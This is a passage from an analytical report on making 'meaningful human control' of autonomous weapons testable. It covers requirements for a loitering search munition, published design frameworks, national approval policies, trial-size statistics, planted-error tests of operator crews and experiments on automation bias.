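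The 95 per cent figure behind requirement 5 looks more technical but raises the same issue, because choosing it means accepting that one judgement in twenty will come too late. Suppose the ministry wants to allow for 99 per cent of judgements, and that these take up to 22 seconds. The munition must then send its image 28 seconds before impact, from 1.4 kilometres away. With the same lens, a person half a metre across would cover between three and four pixels instead of five, so the picture may be harder to judge. A better, more expensive camera could solve this. Engineers can work out what each choice would cost, but that doesn't settle how much a ministry should spend to give the slowest operators enough time.

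Requirement 9 contains the largest value judgement. If a munition breaks off its attack when it loses contact, the enemy can easily defend against it by jamming the link. If it continues, it attacks without any possibility of human intervention. Horowitz and Scharre's definition permits a munition that continues, while Amoroso and Tamburrini's definition excludes even one that breaks off. Engineers can build either, but testing will not show which one the ministry should order.

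### Published design methods

The four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived from the tracking and tracing conditions also apply to the munition.

The system must first have a **moral operational design domain**. Car makers use "operational design domain" for the conditions in which an automated driving system can work, such as certain roads and weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the conditions in which a system morally ought to operate. The munition may be able to search a suburb, but the ministry may decide that it should not. Requirements 2 to 4 enforce part of such a domain. Engineers can also use geofencing, which keeps a machine inside a boundary, or borrow the "envelope protection" that stops a pilot from steering an aircraft outside its safe limits. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a similar restriction that would keep armed ground robots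 on open battlefields and out of cities.

People and machines must also have **compatible representations** of the system and its surroundings. In the paper's example, a driver believes the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control. A munition crew could make a worse mistake by assuming the munition waits for approval when it attacks unless someone aborts. None of the thirteen requirements covers this, so the method has exposed a gap. A fourteenth could require testers to pause a trial at random, ask operators what the munition will do next, and count the correct answers.

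The third property is that people should have authority only over what they have the ability to control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. An operator with an abort button and three seconds to use it has the authority to stop a strike but not the ability, so it would be unfair to blame that operator for the result.

The last property is an **explicit link** between what the machine does and what people decided. People should know when they are making a morally important decision, and investigators should be able to trace an outcome back to the decisions behind it. Requirement 12 helps with tracing, but it covers only records of what happens during an operation. To find out who accepted the 1-in-1,000 error rate, investigators would also need the design records. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend a "value hierarchy", a diagram that connects a general value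 to specific norms and then to design requirements. A ministry could draw one for the requirements in the table, with "meaningful human control" at the top and the 200-metre figure at the bottom.

They consider the four properties necessary but not sufficient. They also write that the properties do not translate directly into design guidelines, and that determining how much of each is enough requires careful study of the particular situation. The properties are therefore more useful for finding missing requirements than for deciding what level each requirement should specify.

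Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviewed official statements, policy papers and academic papers from 2013 to 2021 and combined their common features. The resulting framework has five elements:

- awareness of the weapon and its surroundings
- weaponeering, which broadly means matching the weapon and its settings to the target
- control of the context in which the weapon operates
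- predictability
- accountability

The framework is most useful for showing the order in which these elements depend on each other. Awareness informs weaponeering and control of the context, awareness and context control make prediction possible, and accountability depends on all the earlier elements. For example, a commander who knows that a munition's target profile matches an airport radar can choose a different weapon or keep this one away from airports. The commander can then predict what the chosen weapon will strike and answer for the result.

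Kwik also separates three reasons a person may lack awareness. They may not understand the system, they may trust it too much, or they may not know enough about the place where it is operating. Each needs a different remedy. A better camera helps operators learn about the place, but it could increase their overtrust if a sharp picture persuades them that the machine is never wrong.

One of the article's peer reviewers singled out the idea that predictability and accountability are goals of human control rather than parts of it. This distinction helps engineers, who can install a camera or a timer but can achieve predictability only through such components. The reviewer also suspected that the framework underestimates how hard it is to see why artificial intelligence behaves as it does.

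These two methods mostly guide design, while Devitt's advance control directive records what a commander decides before a launch. A team of commanders, lawyers, technical specialists and simulation experts would first rehearse the operation in a simulator. They would slow down fast events, such as a missile attack, and speed up slow ones, such as weeks of undersea surveillance, until people could follow each decision. The commander would then sign a directive stating which missions and conditions it authorises, which risks the commander accepts, who is responsible for which functions, and what the system must record.

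Under requirements 2 and 4 in the table, a commander must enter a surveyed margin and a number of strikes. The directive would record those figures and the reasons for them. Devitt argues that a commander who signs it with partial or misleading information isn't acting autonomously, like a patient who agrees to treatment after hearing only half the facts. The manufacturer would therefore have to disclose the munition's known errors before anyone signed.

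The medical comparison also gives a reason for caution. Devitt reports extensive evidence that directives about future medical care fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and unexpectedly. She answers that engineers, unlike doctors, can restrict the system to a few functions that people can plan for. This is more convincing for the smart torpedo she mentions, sent to disable a particular ship, than for a munition over farmland where people come and go. Devitt deliberately leaves the legal and ethical limits to whoever writes each directive.

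Devitt also describes a hazard in designing the operator's screen. A sensor may report 95 per cent confidence that it has found an enemy truck, but the figure only describes how closely the object matches what the sensor was trained to recognise. If the enemy has put out cardboard cut-outs to deceive the sensor, there may be no trucks at all. If a contract required the munition to display its confidence, compliance would be easy to verify, but the display might mislead the crew.

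Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, offer a more general framework. They define meaningful human control as a combination of human understanding, the ability to intervene, and traceable responsibility. They would match a machine's authority to the risk of the task. A machine could decide by itself in routine work such as data entry, and propose decisions under human supervision in moderately risky work. In high-risk operations, which they say include deploying autonomous weapons, it could only support the people who make the final decision.

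Taken literally, this excludes the search munition, because it selects which radar to attack. A ministry that has already decided to buy the munition gets little help from the classification, and an undecided ministry would want to see an argument for it. Liu and Xu's narrower point, that a human correction must change what the system does, is more useful. Requirement 8 tests this for the abort command.

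### Design and approval duties in national policy

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 contains several duties that could serve as broad requirements from which engineers derive detailed specifications. Designers must give trained operators an interface they can readily understand, show them the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The system must keep its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. Testers must check that the system works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. After any later software change, they must check that critical safety features haven't been weakened.

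A contractor would still have to turn "readily understand" into something like requirement 13. The directive also leaves open the main value judgement about the abort link. Its definition of an autonomous weapon system, which Devitt quotes, covers weapons whether or not an operator can override them, so the senior officials who review such weapons could approve the search munition with or without a link.

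The directive exempts from that review some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks, but not the search munition, which searches for its targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, so approval that is demanding in peacetime may be much quicker in a war, when the army most wants the weapon and has the least time to test it.

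Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), covers artificial intelligence throughout the Ministry of Defence rather than a class of weapons. It gives directions on governance, development and assurance over a system's whole life. Project teams have to assess ethical risks, and designated senior officers oversee responsible use. The publication builds on ethical principles from 2022, one of which calls for clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life.

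The two policies would therefore cover different systems. The American directive would apply to the search munition even if the munition compared radar signals with a fixed list and used no artificial intelligence, but the British publication might not. The British publication would also cover a program that only recommended targets to a person, whereas the American directive deals with weapon systems. A government that wanted to control both the munition and the software that suggests where to send it would need both approaches.

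Australia divides control into stages, which Devitt summarises. Designers work within legal and policy limits and build in safeguards. Testers then verify the software, measure its reliability and identify its limitations, and lawyers conduct the weapon review. Later, the government and the military give strategic guidance and approve the deployment. Finally, commanders set the permissions and operating limits for the weapon's use. These stages help to identify who should choose each value in the table. For example, ministers could set the error rate during design, and the commander could enter the surveyed margin just before launch.

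### Procurement contracts and legal scenarios

A requirement usually binds a manufacturer only if it is in the contract. According to a description published by UNODA, a 2026 SIPRI report examined how states are changing their procurement to adopt military artificial intelligence faster, including for autonomous weapons. It also considered how states could use those changes to meet their legal obligations and their commitments on responsible use.

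Faster procurement could help or harm human control. If the ministry tests an early version of the munition within months, it may discover in time that crews need 22 seconds to judge an image, not 14. But if it skips the trials and signs a contract that requires only "appropriate human oversight", the manufacturer can comply with almost any abort button, and the ministry will have to pay extra for a better camera later.

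UNIDIR's field manual can help with validation. UNODA describes it as a catalogue of realistic scenarios in which armed forces might use autonomous weapons in the air, on land and at sea, in wars between states and in other armed conflicts. Each scenario comes with questions that guide a legal analysis. UNIDIR presented the manual in March 2026 to help states work through the law.

Engineers already use similar scenarios. Standard 29148 defines an operational scenario as an imagined sequence of events in which a product interacts with its users and surroundings, and recommends using such scenarios to evaluate requirements. A ministry could take one of the legal scenarios, follow the search munition through it minute by minute, and see whether the thirteen requirements give people what they need to answer the legal questions. For example, the radar might drive into a village after the munition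 has sent its image. Requirement 5 guarantees only one image, taken 20 seconds before impact, when the radar might still be in open country. At 40 kilometres an hour, the radar could travel more than 200 metres in that time. The engineers would have to require continuous video.

### What happens to "timely" and "sufficient"

A critic can object that specification only moves the vagueness into words such as "timely" and "sufficient", much as Crootof predicted. This is a good objection to the many published definitions that stop at such words. Even INCOSE, which tells engineers to avoid "appropriate", lists it among the characteristics of a good requirement and uses "acceptable risk" in its definition of one.

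The objection is weaker if the work goes a step further. In the search-munition case, "timely" became 20 seconds, which is the sum of three measured delays, a safety margin and the time within which crews make 95 per cent of their judgements. A reviewer who thinks 20 seconds is too short can argue that the trials used unusually good crews, that the link is slower in practice, or that 95 per cent is too low. More trials can settle the first two points. The third is a disagreement about values, but both sides can see what they disagree about and how much time choosing 99 per cent would add.

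"Sufficient information" takes longer to specify because someone must first ask what the information is for. An operator deciding whether to abort needs to see whether civilians are near the radar. Testers can then show crews images with and without civilians and count how often they correctly say whether civilians are present. The pass mark of 48 out of 50 is still debatable, but that is a narrower question than whether the operator had meaningful control, and reviewers who apply the mark to the same results will reach the same verdict.

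The critic is right that a clear threshold may be poorly chosen. A ministry that wants to approve the munition could set the pass mark at 30, and the requirement would be just as verifiable. Publishing the value and the reasons for it would make it harder to do this unnoticed. But an army may refuse to publish such values because an enemy could use them. An enemy who knew about the 2-second rule for a lost link, for example, would know how long to jam the link.

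The ministry also cannot be sure that any list of requirements is complete. The munition could pass all thirteen tests and then be used by a crew at the end of a 14-hour shift, or in a place where civilians shelter beside military vehicles because they think they are safer there. The ministry can add a limit on working hours once somebody thinks of it. Until then, keeping "meaningful human control" in the contract as the parent requirement gives a reviewer grounds to reject a munition that has passed every test.

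## Testing whether the human control works

Testers can find out whether the search munition behaves as its users expect, whether its operators understand it, and whether they can stop a wrong attack in time. Each question needs its own test, because nobody can test for "meaningful human control" as a single property. For example, the munition may behave predictably while its operator's screen is blank, or an alert operator may send an abort command that arrives too late to stop the attack.

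Supporters of the requirement have recognized the need for a test but have not supplied one. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024) warned the Group of Governmental Experts about "nominal" control and asked states to consider how to verify compliance with whatever definition they agreed on, but it did not propose a measure.

### Does the munition do what its users expect?

The simplest measure is a failure rate, the share of trials in which the munition does something its specification forbids, such as attacking an airport radar. Suppose the ministry wants 95 per cent confidence that this rate is below 1 per cent. If the true rate were exactly 1 per cent, the munition would have a 0.99 chance of passing each trial, and a 0.99ⁿ chance of passing *n* independent trials in a row. The tester needs enough trials to make such a lucky run no more than 5 per cent likely:

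0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

So the munition must complete 299 trials without a failure. If the ministry allows one failure, it needs 473 trials, and if it allows two, it needs 628. It must set the number of allowed failures before the trials begin, because a tester who keeps adding trials until the weapon passes will approve too many bad weapons.

The test is also stricter than the 1 per cent limit. A munition that fails once in 200 attacks is well within the limit, but it would complete 299 trials without a failure only 22 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, a munition would have to fail no more than about once in 2,800 attacks.

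A good result applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Suppose the munition attacks half of the airport radars it detects, but only one trial area in 200 contains an airport. Its failure rate across the trials is then 0.25 per cent, and it passes the whole series nearly half the time. If an army then uses it beside an airport, it will attack the airport's radar about half the time. The ministry therefore needs a separate series of 299 trials for each condition that matters, or 2,990 trials for ten conditions. Testers can do much of this cheaply by playing recorded signals to the sensor, but they need different recordings because repeating the same one adds little information.

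A test helps only if someone acts on what it reveals. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems and studied four systems that had brought down the wrong aircraft. One was the American Patriot, which shot down a British jet and an American jet in two of its 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. The Patriot mistook the British jet for a missile that homes in on radars, partly because its criteria covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have. Its equipment for telling friend from foe also worked badly, and a Pentagon task force later wrote that many training exercises had already revealed this.

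### Do the operators understand it?

Pausing a trial to ask operators what the munition will do next is a reasonable test of understanding, but the share of correct answers can mislead. If the munition attacks in 95 of 100 situations, an operator who always answers "it will attack" will score 95 per cent without understanding how it behaves. Testers should therefore score unusual situations separately, such as a lost link, two radars side by side, or a civilian radar that nearly fits the target profile.

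Bode and Watts set out three preconditions for meaningful human control. Operators must know how a system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the system's decisions instead of over-trusting it. They should also be able to abort.

The Patriot crews lacked much of this knowledge. The US Army had treated the system's classification errors as a software problem that engineers would soon fix, and had not explained them to the crews. It had also cut their training as its confidence in the automatic mode grew. A 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision to fire at the British jet. Much of this account comes from John Hawley, an army engineering psychologist who has worked on the Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years and described the problems in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

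An operator can also give the right answer by luck. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a soldier in a tank whose data feed warns of civilians in front of a target. The enemy has faked the feed, but civilians happen to be there. The soldier's belief is true, but the soldier would have believed it even if the street had been empty, so by Nozick's condition the soldier does not know that civilians are present. A questionnaire could not distinguish this soldier from a well-informed one, so testers would have to change the facts and see whether the soldier's answer changed.

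### Planting wrong targets

Testers can use the same idea to check whether operators can change the outcome. They run simulated attacks and, without warning the crew, make the munition choose targets it should not attack, such as a radar beside a clinic. They count how many of these attacks the crew stops in time. The crew should use the real control station with its real delays, because on a laptop with a sharper picture they might stop attacks they would fail to stop in the field.

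In an invented example, a crew supervises 300 simulated attacks, 50 of them on wrong targets. The crew tries to abort 46 of the 50, but three commands arrive too late, so it stops 43, or 86 per cent. With a sample this small, the crew's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 93 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a crew stops at least 95 per cent of attacks on wrong targets, testers would have to see it stop 59 in a row.

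A crew could also stop all 50 by aborting every attack, so testers need to count the correct attacks that it aborts as well:

| | Wrong attacks stopped in time | Correct attacks aborted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First crew | 43 of 50 (86%) | 25 of 250 (10%) | 2.36 |
| Second crew | 48 of 50 (96%) | 100 of 250 (40%) | 2.00 |

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve:

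d′ = z(wrong attacks stopped) − z(correct attacks aborted)

The first crew's d′ is 1.08 − (−1.28) = 2.36, where guessing would give 0. The second crew reaches a pass mark of 48 out of 50 and the first does not, but only because the second aborts more often. It is worse at telling wrong targets from right ones. If its commander objected to aborting so many valid attacks on radars and the crew cut its unnecessary aborts to 10 per cent, it would probably stop only about 76 per cent of the wrong attacks. The ministry therefore needs to set a limit for each kind of mistake.

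Radiologists have taken a similar test. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of artificial intelligence in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The review warns against applying these figures directly to medical practice, partly because the researchers had simulated the AI. The figures apply even less directly to munitions, but they show that a planted-error test can reveal a weakness that people would not expect in someone with years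 of experience.

Such a test can mislead mainly because people look harder when they expect mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, warnings made participants less likely to adopt an AI's bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people relied too heavily on a constantly accurate aid more often than on one of varying accuracy. In the example above, one target in six was wrong, which would keep most crews alert. Planting only one wrong target in 100 would be more realistic, but testers would need 5,900 simulated attacks to include 59 wrong targets. They could divide these among many crews, but the result would then describe crews in general rather than any particular crew.

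Tests should also include tired crews. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports an experiment on detecting undersea threats. An automatic aid did not improve detection when participants were alert, and tired participants became more confident in their false alarms.

The results for the munition and the crew can be multiplied only if the crew does as well on targets the munition misidentifies as it does on others. If the munition chooses a wrong target in 1 attack out of 100 and the crew stops 86 per cent of those attacks, multiplying gives about 1 attack in 700 that hits a wrong target. But smoke that disrupts the munition's sensor may also obscure the crew's video. If smoke causes the munition's errors and the crew stops only 40 per cent of wrong attacks in smoke, the rate rises to about 1 in 170.

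Testers cannot run this test on a munition without an abort link, but people who accept control at launch can test the commander the same way. They could plant faults in launch plans, such as a map that omits an airport or a two-hour-old survey, and count how many of those plans the commander rejects.

### How readily do people accept a machine's advice?

The experimental evidence on automation bias (accepting a machine's output too readily) is more mixed than campaigners or armed forces tend to suggest. If the bias were universal and severe, operators would rarely stop a wrong attack, and requiring their supervision would achieve little.

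*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. With AI advice, the chance of changing their answer was 19 per cent for people least familiar with AI, 29 per cent for those with moderate familiarity and 22 per cent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

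However, these percentages do not measure automation bias by themselves, because changing an answer is not a mistake when the advice is right. It was also reasonable for the participants to take advice, because they were bad at the task. In five practice rounds with no time limit, they identified an average of 2.65 aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 2.5.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. This time they looked at good and bad advice separately. In the easier rounds where the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for skill in the practice rounds, knowledge of AI and other differences. This suggests that training may help, but cadets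 differ from the public in many ways, and Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved that training caused the difference.

Both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. Some of this may have come from confidence in their own first answers rather than distrust of the machine. But distrust can also cause deaths. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the *Vincennes*, and write that its computer system had correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner. Bode and Watts, drawing on the Pentagon's investigation, report that the system could not determine aircraft types. The crew did misread other data from the system, so the case still illustrates too little trust, though less simply.

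The cadet experiment tested errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, but not errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gives no warning. The search munition attacks unless its operator aborts, so the operator's most likely mistake is an omission. The cadets' 8.3 per cent may not be a good guide to how often that would happen.

Two other military experiments reached opposite results. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had 558 people identify enemies and civilians in simulated drone strikes while a robot gave random advice. The Engineer's *Study shows alarming level of trust in AI* reports that two-thirds let the advice influence them although they knew the robot could be wrong. *Study*, a summary from the lead researcher's university, UC Merced, reports that people's first choices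 were right about 70 per cent of the time and their final choices about 50 per cent, no better than chance.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by contrast, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting aid. According to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers found strong evidence that people distrusted the aid, especially when many civilians might die. A Carnegie Endowment article (2026), apparently describing the same research, adds that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, but that more detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias but warned against relying on a single study.

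That result eases the worry that operators obey blindly, but it does not show that they catch the aid's mistakes. People can approve fewer of a machine's recommendations and still be unable to tell the good ones from the bad. In the same study, explanations of the AI's output reduced distrust, which is an improvement only if the recommendations people then accept are correct.

The results of the two experiments can both be true. Holbrook's participants saw the images only briefly and never learned whether they were right, so they had little to rely on except the robot's assessment. The Israeli participants were military personnel who used a realistic system to judge strikes. A ministry cannot assume from either result that its own crews will trust the munition too much or too little.

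Crews also need enough time to use their judgement. The Patriot crew that shot down the British jet had about a minute. In January 2020, according to Bode and Watts, an Iranian crew had about ten seconds to interpret its radar data and could not reach its superiors before it shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176 people. Bode and Watts argue that blaming "human error" in such cases diverts attention from how the system limited the operators' choices. But they chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how often operators succeed, and the Iranian details come partly from officials with an interest in blaming the crew. Still, ten seconds gives even a well-trained crew very little time to question what it sees.

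### Approvals that last seconds

The best-known example of nominal control comes from Gaza, where officers reportedly approved Lavender's recommendations in about twenty seconds. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), they used that time mainly to confirm one demographic characteristic and did not examine how the system had classified the person.

The sourcing is too weak to treat this as settled. *Signals in the Noise* cites 2024 work by Human Rights Watch and the journalist Yuval Abraham, who relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The many later accounts of the twenty seconds may not be independent of his. Kahn and colleagues, citing a *Washington Post* investigation, consider the initial reports that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". They attribute the system's use to the confidence level Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right,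 the main fault may have been a permissive policy rather than inattentive officers, though a policy can also reduce a human check to a formality.

The reports also concern a decision aid, not an autonomous weapon system. Armed forces are using such aids to work much faster. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes the American admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI cut processes that took hours or days to seconds. His statement does not show how well people would catch a wrong recommendation.

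A planted-error test could show whether this is true, for a decision aid as well as for a munition. If officers check only one characteristic, they will approve nearly every civilian planted in the test who has it. That would be much better evidence than the twenty seconds, which may be enough to confirm an isolated radar that staff have studied all morning. Even an hour is not enough if the screen doesn't show the information that matters.

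### Pass marks for a weapon review

Several of these measures could serve as pass marks in a weapon review. The figures below are again only illustrations.

| Measure | Possible pass mark | Who should set it | When to repeat the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munition's failure rate | No failures in 299 trials for each condition of use | A minister, because the figure accepts some attacks on wrong targets | After any change to the software or sensor |
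| Operator's predictions | 18 of 20 unusual situations correct | The training command, with the engineers who know the faults | For each new operator, and after any change in behaviour |
| Wrong attacks stopped in time | 59 of 59 | A minister for the rate, engineers for the latest useful moment to abort | After any change to the screen, the link or the number of munitions per operator |
| Correct attacks aborted | At most 10 per cent | The military command, because it bears the cost | Together with the test of wrong attacks |

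The legal reviewer should not choose these figures alone, but has to decide whether the trials resemble the intended use. If every trial took place in a desert, the reviewer can approve the munition only for deserts. Because the review happens before most crews have trained, the reviewer could approve the weapon on the condition that each crew passes the operator tests before using it.

Other measures would make poor criteria for passing the test. An operator can meet a minimum time per approval while staring at the wrong part of the screen. Operators' ratings of how much they trust the system don't show whether that trust is justified. The number of attacks that crews abort in real operations is also ambiguous, since a crew that never aborts may be inattentive or may have had only correct targets.

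Critics can reasonably object that the phrase "meaningful human control" doesn't specify any of these numbers, but some results are clear without an agreed pass mark. A crew that stops 5 out of 50 does not have meaningful control under any definition that requires people to be able to intervene, even if it has abort buttons. A test can therefore disprove a ministry's claim that its operators are in control.

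The test works only if the people who want to sell or use the munition do not choose the planted targets. A manufacturer that knows the targets in advance can train the demonstration crew to recognise those 59 pictures, and the crew will then pass without being any better at spotting a clinic it has never seen.
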